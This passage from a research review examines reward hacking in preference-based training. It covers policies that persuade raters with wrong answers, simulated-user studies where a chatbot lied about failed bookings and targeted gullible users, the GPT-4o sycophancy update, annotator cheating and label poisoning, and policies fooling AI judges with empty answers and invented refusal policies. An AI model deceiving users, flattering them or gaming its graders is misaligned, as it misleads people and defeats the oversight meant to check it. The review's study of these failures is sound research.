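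The critics then gave both models the full story. The longer input required a different policy model, so they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it chose an answer, and instructed the reward model to distrust unverified quotations. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the training reward, and the pattern they had called reward hacking disappeared.

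To separate the causes, the critics reran the new setup with the story cut short for the policy and hidden from the reward model, as in the original. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text was responsible for most of the gain. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text alone cannot explain it. The change of model or the new instructions must also have mattered, but the critics did not test those separately.

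The critics count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. But if the reward rises while accuracy stays flat near chance, as in this last run, the policy may still be earning its extra reward with more persuasive wrong answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues' definition of hacking includes cases where true quality stays flat as well as cases where it falls. The critics' rerun shows that this setup no longer made accuracy worse, but not that nobody would have been fooled.

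They did not repeat the human study, so they could not measure that directly. They also reran only one of the three training setups. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the group had a small academic budget. They based their argument about the task-specific reward model on the fact that its inputs also lacked the story, not on a new training run.

The critics found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A policy might write dense, unreadable code to fit the limit, or add complications to cover requirements that had been cut off. That could account for some of the tangled programs. The critics did not test this either, and said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

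### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately built flaws into the supervision to study how flawed supervision affects a model. They had not instructed the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They argued that real raters in a hurry cannot check every claim against a long document, and that a reward model without the document imitates this. Earlier studies of debate between AI systems had also used judges who could not see the passage. They defended the shortened stories on the grounds that popular training software also truncates its inputs and many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

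The point about hurried raters is a good one, but it covers only part of the setup. A hurried reader with the passage on screen can still look up a name or search for a quotation, as the evaluators in Wen's own study could. The reward model could do neither, so it was more limited than a busy person. The critics add that judges in the debate studies had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

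The raters' haste also doesn't explain why the policy should lack the full story. A developer might truncate inputs to save money, as the researchers say, but this limits what the policy can learn under any reward. If most questions can't be answered from the truncated text, accuracy will stay near 50% even with a perfect rater. That correctness did not improve in the reading runs is therefore weak evidence about preference-based training, and it should not count as evidence that the policy learned to persuade raters instead of answering correctly.

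The human results are harder to dismiss. Training made the policy's arguments more convincing to a reward model, and its wrong answers then also convinced people, even though they could read the whole passage and were paid more for spotting mistakes. Many tricks that work on a reward model, such as strings of nonsense, are obvious to any human reader, but the reading study shows that some also work on people, at least when they have three minutes and the policy has no better way to raise its reward.

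The programming result holds up best. Most problem descriptions were complete, evaluators could run the code, and training on the full answer key improved correctness, so the policy could have learned to write better programs. The weakness is that the reward was based on only two easy tests. Wen and colleagues had evidence that people check programs in much the same way, but they did not train on human ratings of programs. Their result depends on using an automated check in place of a careless person during training, though real people judged the outcome.

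The critics' successful run does not rule out the danger when a policy can find the right answer. Convincing errors can become more common even while accuracy rises, as in the previous section's worked example, and a policy that answers 72% of questions correctly may have become better at defending its answers to the other 28%. Nobody in the dispute measured this in the repaired setup. The decisive experiment would combine the two studies by giving the policy and reward model the full text and having people judge the final answers under a time limit.

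The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say it has already led models to do so in deployed products, where the ratings came from users. They question how strong the effect is in ordinary training, where the ratings come from annotators.

### Users as raters

Developers get user ratings continuously and for free, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but users have a stake in the answer. They may believe the mistakes in their own prompts, as Shapira and colleagues suspected. They may also want comfort, permission or a quick success, and may rate the conversation before any bad consequences appear.

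In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on such ratings could do. One of them later joined the group that reran the reading experiment. The 2024 team used language models to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies. The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to behave safely. After each round of conversations, the team trained it to make highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then started again with the updated chatbot.

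In one scenario, a user asks for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination, so that the user might no longer want the ticket. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the assistant that hides error messages.

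In other scenarios, users rewarded the chatbot for telling them what they wanted to hear. Some said they were tempted to return to drugs or violence and gave it high ratings for encouraging them. Others asked about politics while revealing their own opinions. The chatbot was already sycophantic before this training and often agreed with them, but training on their ratings made it agree more strongly, even with extreme views. Williams and colleagues note that research had not settled how much of the sycophancy in ordinary chatbots comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text they were first trained on.

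Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting chatbot almost never produced them in most scenarios. This surprised the researchers, because their method finds new behaviour only by random sampling. They think training can pick up subtle differences between acceptable replies. If a slightly more indulgent reply gets a better rating, the next version of the chatbot starts out slightly more indulgent. Extreme behaviour can develop this way even if it never appears in the first round.

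### Targeting a small minority

Because it is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards harmful advice, the team repeated the conversations about drugs, violence and similar temptations with two kinds of simulated user. Most valued sound advice, but a minority were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and their descriptions hinted at this. Even when only 2% of users belonged to this minority, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving well with everyone else. It also learned to do this from cues other than a description that called the user gullible.

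Ratings from the sensible 98% of users do not stop the chatbot from learning to give harmful replies to the gullible 2%. The policy can respond differently to different prompts, so good ratings from other users do not reduce the reward for a harmful reply to a gullible one. The majority's ratings protect gullible users only if the chatbot cannot tell the two groups apart.

This selectiveness also makes the behaviour hard to find. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of the users in training were gullible, the scores did not differ. Those tests contain few prompts like the ones gullible users sent in training, so they do not trigger the behaviour.

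Ordinary precautions had mixed results. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. It also improved scores on the public tests, which could make a harmful chatbot look safer. The team also tried using a separate AI model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them, which often helped. In the booking scenario, though, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and more often talked users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

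Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of human raters, and wrote the instructions that told those users what to reward. The results therefore show what training does if people rate that way, but not how many people do. They argue that a small minority is plausible, and a small minority is enough to produce the effect when the policy can target those users. In one scenario, users who follow the chatbot's advice to try something harmful always have a good experience, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

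Annotators are usually harder to game than users. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share, whereas users reveal their opinions, moods and needs in the conversation. This difference disappears when annotators rate their own chats with the model, as they sometimes do. Because annotators are usually harder to game, Williams and colleagues regard Wen's human results as a conservative estimate of what training on user ratings could do. The dispute over the reading runs weakens that argument, but the reasoning about what a policy can learn about its rater does not depend on those runs.

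Recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for people, have learned from users' reactions for much longer than chatbots have. Williams and colleagues cite two earlier projects that found that these systems have an incentive to influence their users. Those projects also used simulated users, so they add to the evidence that the incentive exists but do not measure its effect on real people.

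### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

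This is better evidence than a simulation of what happens in a commercial product, but weaker evidence of the cause. OpenAI had made several changes at once and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the user ratings. Its explanation is an informed judgement by people who could see the training data. It is also unclear how many users were fooled. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may believe the praise or simply enjoy it, and only believing it is a mistake about the answer's quality.

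Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The trial relied on the same kind of people whose ratings had helped to train the model, a practice Ziegler and colleagues had warned about six years earlier.

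## Do the people who supply ratings cheat too?

Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators and paid them for accuracy, so most of the mistakes they recorded were probably honest. Commercial annotators often work under different terms. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. A contractor interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a client who sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India who compared pairs of AI answers said the platform suspended their account after about three days and paid them nothing. These are individual accounts, but they show why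 reading carefully can leave annotators worse off.

Developers try to catch careless work by comparing annotators' ratings with one another or with those of their own staff. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI chose its annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers. Such checks expose random clicking, but they also give annotators a reason to guess what the checker would say, even when they disagree with it.

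Annotators might stop reading because of poor pay and tight deadlines. An annotator who cares how the finished model behaves might instead read carefully and then lie to influence it.

### Saving effort

Clicking at random, the laziest way to rate, weakens the training signal without misdirecting it. Suppose careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B 88% of the time, which implies a two-point gap between the reward model's scores. If a fifth of the recorded choices are random clicks, A wins only 80% of the time and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.4, but the reward model still ranks A first.

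An annotator who follows a crude rule does more damage than one who clicks at random. Always picking the longer answer takes hardly more effort, and it consistently rewards length. The workers who rated summaries for OpenAI may have done something similar when they favoured copied sentences, which were quick to check.

Some evidence suggests that unreliable ratings in real preference data lean in a particular direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two RLHF datasets and removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. However, inconsistency does not prove cheating, because people also contradict themselves when they have no settled opinion, the explanation Ghafouri and colleagues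 emphasise.

### Handing the work to a chatbot

The best-known estimate of how often crowd workers use AI comes from a writing task rather than a rating task. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a dollar each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers around the start of June 2023.

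The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for a 2019 study. It was right on 97–99% of test examples. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries as more likely synthetic than not, and 15 as at least 98% likely to be, so the researchers estimated that 33–46% came from a chatbot. Keystroke records supported the classifier. It labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human, and most of the summaries it labelled synthetic contained pasted text that had little in common with the original abstract. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence intervals around the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

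A larger follow-up on Prolific, a platform for research participants, gave similar results. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model for the same kind of task. They then divided another 720 workers among nine versions of the task to test ways of discouraging this. Usage was 27.6% with no restrictions and 24.0% when the instructions asked workers not to use AI. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers also displayed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Workers' own reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who left strong evidence of use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it when asked afterwards.

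Not all of this was cheating, since many of the workers had not been told to avoid it. The synthetic summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human-written ones (40% against 31%), so a client who wanted only a good summary might have been better off. But a developer who pays for preference labels wants a person's judgement, so even a competent answer from a chatbot defeats the purpose.

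The figures don't apply directly to preference labels. Writing a summary takes several minutes, and a chatbot saves most of that time. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so an annotator who doesn't want to read them can just guess. Annotators are probably more tempted to use a chatbot when they must also explain their choice or pass an accuracy check. The estimates are also three years old, and the researchers expected them to become outdated quickly.

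More recent evidence from the companies that supply training data to AI developers is anecdotal. Futurism, relaying internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, describes a Scale AI project to train Google's systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Contractors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT, and in many cases still got paid. Here too, the problem was mostly with written material rather than ratings.

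For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the three showed him what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, a company that had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it prohibits AI use and removes anyone it catches. The article does not establish how common the practice is, or whether the dismissed contractors used AI to choose ratings or only to write comments.

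One internal document told the staff who review contractors' work to avoid AI-detection software because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead, including repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. When a contractor only chooses between A and B, there is no wording to examine, so the reviewer has little to go on except speed.

### When human feedback is really AI feedback

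If annotators copy a chatbot's choices, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences, including whatever biases it has as a judge. The developer also pays human rates for AI labels that are much cheaper to produce. A developer who uses an AI judge openly can choose the model and test it for biases, but when annotators use one secretly, the developer may not know which model they used, or may even treat their ratings as an independent human check on another AI judge.

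Agreement between annotators can be misleading when they use chatbots. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard agreement check rewards workers whose answers match their peers'. If several workers consult the same chatbot, their copied answers may match better than honest ones would.

Their remedy is to ask a chatbot the same questions and reward only the agreement that its answers can't explain. Suppose workers label comments as toxic or harmless, and the developer's chatbot has called a group of these comments toxic. Within that group, a worker gains a point when their label for a comment matches a peer's label for the same comment, and loses a point when it matches the peer's label for a different comment. Honest workers gain more points than they lose because they notice things about each comment that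 the chatbot's label does not capture. A worker who copies the chatbot calls every comment in the group toxic, so the gains and losses cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated cheaters to real datasets of subjective labels. Of the methods they compared, it was the most reliable at finding workers who guessed or copied. It works best if the developer's chatbot is the one the workers used. It may miss someone who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's answer.

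Checking users is harder because they are unvetted and rate only their own conversations. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from two models, one of which the developer already knows is better, and giving less weight to ratings from users who often prefer the weaker model. This could filter out careless ratings, but it would not catch a user who asked a good chatbot to choose.

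### Misreporting to steer the model

An annotator may also want the finished model to share their tastes or politics. Because the developer combines their ratings with other people's, dishonest ratings sometimes achieve this better than honest ones.

Suppose two raters evaluate two answers, and the developer trains the model to give the answer with the higher total value. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about sources. Answer A is fairly short and cites some sources, while answer B is very short and cites none. The numbers below come from an example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), but brevity and sources are added here for illustration.

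| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first rater | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second rater | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value the first rater pretends to see | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the model learns to give answer A. The first rater can make it give B instead by pretending to dislike sources as much as they like brevity. This raises their own benefit from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers the second rater's from 0.50 to 0. Real annotators report choices instead of values, so the first rater would have to keep choosing answers without sources until the reward model learned the dislike.

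Standard reward modelling has a similar weakness when annotators differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture. It then behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Voters can hurt a strong rival to their favourite by ranking it last, whatever they think of it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences in this setting.

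Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single dishonest rater can make one published training method produce an almost worthless policy. In their worst case, each honest rater has only a mild preference, while the dishonest rater pretends to have an extreme one for a feature that nobody values.

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases deliver no more than about 1/k of the benefit that the best policy would. They rely on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must follow one particular voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. *Random dictatorship*, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences.

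Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. All ten have the same second choice, worth just under 1 to each. Following any one rater's preferences produces a total benefit of about 1, whereas the shared second choice would produce nearly 10.

The researchers therefore propose a method that only approximately removes the incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then uses the median across raters. If five raters value length at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1, and the rater at −2 could claim −100 without changing it. Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the policy also approaches the best one for the group.

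Those guarantees require the strong assumptions that the developer knows in advance which features matter and that the policy can change each feature without affecting the others. A chatbot can't easily do that, since a much shorter answer usually has room for fewer sources. A median also ignores how strongly a minority feels, so it can be far from the average when opinions are lopsided. The paper offers proofs but no experiments with annotators.

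Developers could instead pay people to be truthful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward honest opinions even when nobody can check them against a right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think paying raters is often impractical.

There is little evidence that annotators rate strategically. The closest case is a fourth contractor interviewed by Cox, who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst output on purpose. The contractor wanted to sabotage the models rather than push them toward a point of view, and doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were also rating. A lone annotator would normally have little influence, so coordinated groups are a more plausible threat.

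Strategic rating and honest error need different remedies. More time, a second camera or a better explanation can help a rater who was fooled, but will not change the verdict of one who knows which answer is better and reports the opposite.

### Poisoned labels

Someone who *poisons* preference data submits false labels to plant a particular behaviour in the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an annotator who prefers harmful replies whenever a certain phrase appears. The trained model might then behave well until a user or the attacker includes that phrase.

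Experiments have produced conflicting results on how hard this is. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) found RLHF "surprisingly robust" to false labels. It suggests RLHF may resist them because it already has to cope with annotators who often disagree. The researchers tried only a limited range of attacks, so the robustness might not extend to others.

In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), by contrast, adding 1,000 to 2,000 false comparisons was enough to make a reward model give higher scores to responses that mentioned a chosen name. A larger dataset may require more. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If so, the share of false labels matters more than their number, and a larger dataset is harder for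 one annotator to poison. Bai and colleagues used roughly 318,000 comparisons for Constitutional AI, so 2,000 false ones would be less than 1% of that dataset and might not be enough.

Honest labels offer limited protection if the planted behaviour depends on a rare phrase, because honest annotators who never see the phrase provide no examples that contradict the false labels. Similarly, the sensible majority's ratings did not protect the gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

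## Can a model game an AI judge, and does a stronger judge prevent it?

An AI judge makes mistakes, even though it doesn't click at random to finish sooner or misreport its preferences to steer the finished model. Because the same judge scores all of the policy's outputs, the same mistakes recur during training.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Maths questions with an answer key should be the easiest for a judge, because it sees the correct answer and only has to decide whether the policy's response matches it. Developers use a judge because simple matching programs reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that these programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average.

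Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, the policy stopped solving problems and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

The researchers then tried ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on other judges, using five question sets. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. The rates varied widely between question sets. Claude accepted a blank space as the answer to 58% of the problems in one maths set, but to none in a set covering many subjects.

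Some newer models have the same weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two models released in 2026 on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening brace, "{", as the answer to 85% of them. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 worthless answers they tried on at most 1.5% of problems.

Zhao and colleagues found a simple remedy. They took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted the ten empty responses only 0.1% of the time, although none of the ten was in its training data. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. This supports the view that gaming comes from faults that a competent team can fix. But the researchers chose the test responses, and a policy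 in training might find others that the judge would wrongly accept.

### From a weak spot to a failed training run

Probing a judge with worthless answers shows which ones it would reward, but not whether a policy will learn to produce them. Huang and colleagues compared what a judge would reward with what a policy learned to produce. They checked each response with a matching program and sent only the rejected ones to a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Adding the judge raised the trained policy's average score on maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

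They then fine-tuned the judge on labelled examples to make it more accurate. On a fixed test set, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the matching program had missed, up from 49%. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

The more accurate judge produced a worse policy. After about 450 rounds of training, the training reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for the policy's responses to 1,000 questions at each checkpoint kept falling. The policy was answering with "{" or long strings of gibberish. Even its best version, from before the collapse, averaged only 55.6 on the benchmarks.

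No policy gamed the original judge, although probing had made it look almost as vulnerable as the fine-tuned one. It accepted empty symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned judge, and gibberish 21% of the time, compared with 11%. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit these flaws. Measurements by Lyu and colleagues suggest another explanation. Averages over many symbols hide the one that matters, "{", which the fine-tuned judge accepted on 63% of problems and the original judge on only 13%.

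Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned new policies on data in which about a quarter of the examples were worthless answers, then trained them against both judges. On hard questions, the policies gamed the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. Which flaw a policy exploits depends partly on how often it already produces a worthless answer, as discussed in a later section.

Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, because Huang and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned judge the question, which the original judge did not see. When Zhao and colleagues hid the question from Qwen2.5-72B, the share of empty responses it accepted on primary-school maths fell from 88% to zero. A judge that sees the question may solve it, find that its own solution matches the answer key, and approve the response without properly checking it. Hiding the question is not a general remedy, because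 on broader reasoning questions acceptance fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often needs the question to make sense of an answer.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Many developers expect a more capable judge to be harder to fool. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used GPT-4o to grade factual answers and warned that weaker judges might accept long, wrong ones.

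Evidence on whether larger judges are harder to fool is mixed. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest rarely accepted empty responses, but it agreed so little with human graders that it was useless as a judge. Among the usable judges, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters were the hardest to fool, and the two largest were easier. Huang and colleagues, however, found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of their worthless answers on average. Their prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question, which may explain much of the difference. A maths-specialised version of the same size accepted 12%, so size alone does not prevent gaming.

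Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict doesn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason through each case five times and took the majority verdict. This reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses from 67% to 51%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 13% to 40%.

Huang and colleagues found that xVerify, which its developers trained to give only a verdict with no written reasoning, was one of the most robust judges they tested. When they trained a policy against it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout. They suggest that misleading text in an answer can steer the reasoning that other judges write before giving a verdict.

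### Training against a judge that reasons

Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so a judge has to assess quality without one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether reasoning makes judges safer in this setting.

Their design resembles the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. A large open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge and scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The team used these scores to train smaller judges, versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. Reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score and then improved through reinforcement learning.

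Each small judge then supplied the reward for training policies with four to eight billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests but was not used to train them.

Non-reasoning judges led to ordinary overoptimisation. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their score from the reference judge rose and then fell. With larger training judges, the reference score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

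Reasoning judges with four or eight billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The policies again received nearly maximum scores from their training judges, but the reference judge's score kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

The team then read about 100 outputs from one of these policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same trick throughout. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model replied that "platform policy" prohibited it from writing any text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a comment that the response had correctly refused, and an invented policy banning exactly this request. The reference judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9.

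The judge already had instructions to look for outputs designed to win a high score and to treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores to outputs that used it.

The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just behind OpenAI's o3 and ahead of Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, where the baseline was the stronger o3-mini.

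Liu and colleagues trained a second Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, and this policy scored higher on those prompts, at 86%. It added requirements to the user's request and then claimed to have met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the extra requirements as the user's own, which counted against the rival answer.

This is clearly gaming, since anyone who had asked for an essay could see that they had not received one. A developer who read a few outputs would notice the problem and would not release the model. The danger is greater when a developer looks only at the scores, or when the exploit is less obvious than a refusal to write.

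### Why agreement did not predict the result

Before training the policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 responses. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's final view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Low |
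| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, without imitating the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitating the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitating the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Two of the judges had almost identical agreement scores, 86.0 and 85.9, but led to opposite results. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement of all produced policies that the reference judge rated poorly.

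The test failed partly because it used ordinary responses, written by other language models before any model was trained against these judges. Few of those responses are likely to have contained an invented policy, so a judge could mishandle every such case and its agreement score would barely change. Training then filled the model's output with the cases that the test had left out. Zhao and colleagues' results show the same problem. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on 500 ordinary answers, but accepted "Solution" as the answer to most questions.

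Agreement scores also count a judge's mistakes whether its scores are too high or too low, while a policy gains mainly from scores that are too high. They can't reveal the reference's own mistakes either. A perfect copy of the reference, gpt-oss-120b, would have scored 100 on the test and given top marks to the invented refusals.

The reasoning judges may have come too close to being such a copy. By imitating the reference judge's reasoning, they could have learned its weaknesses as well as its standards, so a model trained to fool a small judge also learned to fool the reference judge. This would explain why trained models did not fool the reference judge when the small judges had not imitated its reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that detailed supervision makes a judge more effective. They did not check whether the small judges already accepted invented policies before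 the trained models began to produce them, which would help separate the two explanations.

The result also shows that agreement between two judges does not rule out gaming. The Llama policy would have passed a check by a stronger judge, because that judge's score rose along with the training judge's. Disagreement is still a useful warning. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, a stronger judge's score fell while the training judge's score kept rising, which was good evidence of gaming.

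### How independent are different judges?

A developer could consult several judges in the hope that they make different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often their mistakes coincide. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between its errors, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. The formula then gives about 3.5, which matches their estimate. More judges of the same kind would add little, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

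Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, as do models from the same developer or with the same architecture. A strong judge may therefore make fewer mistakes than a weak one, but those that remain may be harder for another strong judge to catch.

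A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper "decision models" and found that both misjudged the same cases. It could not identify the cause, and some of the apparent mistakes may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference labels.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether software agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also reviewed a small set of mostly difficult cases. The judges had agreed on 23 of these, and their verdict matched the human one in 18. The other five show that two strong judges from different companies can be wrong together, but not how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases.

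All these figures describe outputs that no one had optimised against the judges. A policy trained against one judge produces outputs that judge overrates, and on those outputs another judge could share more or fewer of its mistakes than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues' result with GPT-4.1 is more direct evidence, but it comes from one benchmark and policies built on one starting model. Their policies built on Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard.

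### Penalties, scale and human ratings

Liu and colleagues trained their main policies without a KL penalty, a common precaution that might have prevented the problem. They tried four penalty strengths with the largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy gamed the judge at every strength. They did not report the same test for reasoning judges. A penalty might matter more there, because the starting model would rarely invent a rule against writing an essay, and doing so on every request would incur a large penalty. But a penalty strong enough to stop this could also block real improvements.

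The policies in these experiments were small, with at most eight billion parameters in Huang's and Liu's and 1.5 billion in Lyu's. Worryingly, an eight-billion-parameter policy could fool much stronger judges, and a more capable policy might find subtler tricks. But a more capable policy can also earn high scores by doing the work. If its honest essays already scored 8 or 9, an invented refusal would gain it little. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger in frontier models.

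Human ratings would show whether an AI judge still rates a policy's outputs accurately after training, but Liu and colleagues read outputs themselves without collecting systematic ratings. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports an experiment that used AI judges for both training and evaluation. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing which model had written each response or how the evaluation judge had scored it. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), although it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. An AI judge can therefore remain useful after a policy has trained on AI ratings, at least for recognising harm. The judges gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 made their mistakes on a different task, judging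 whether a response was good.

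## Does grading against a written rubric prevent it?

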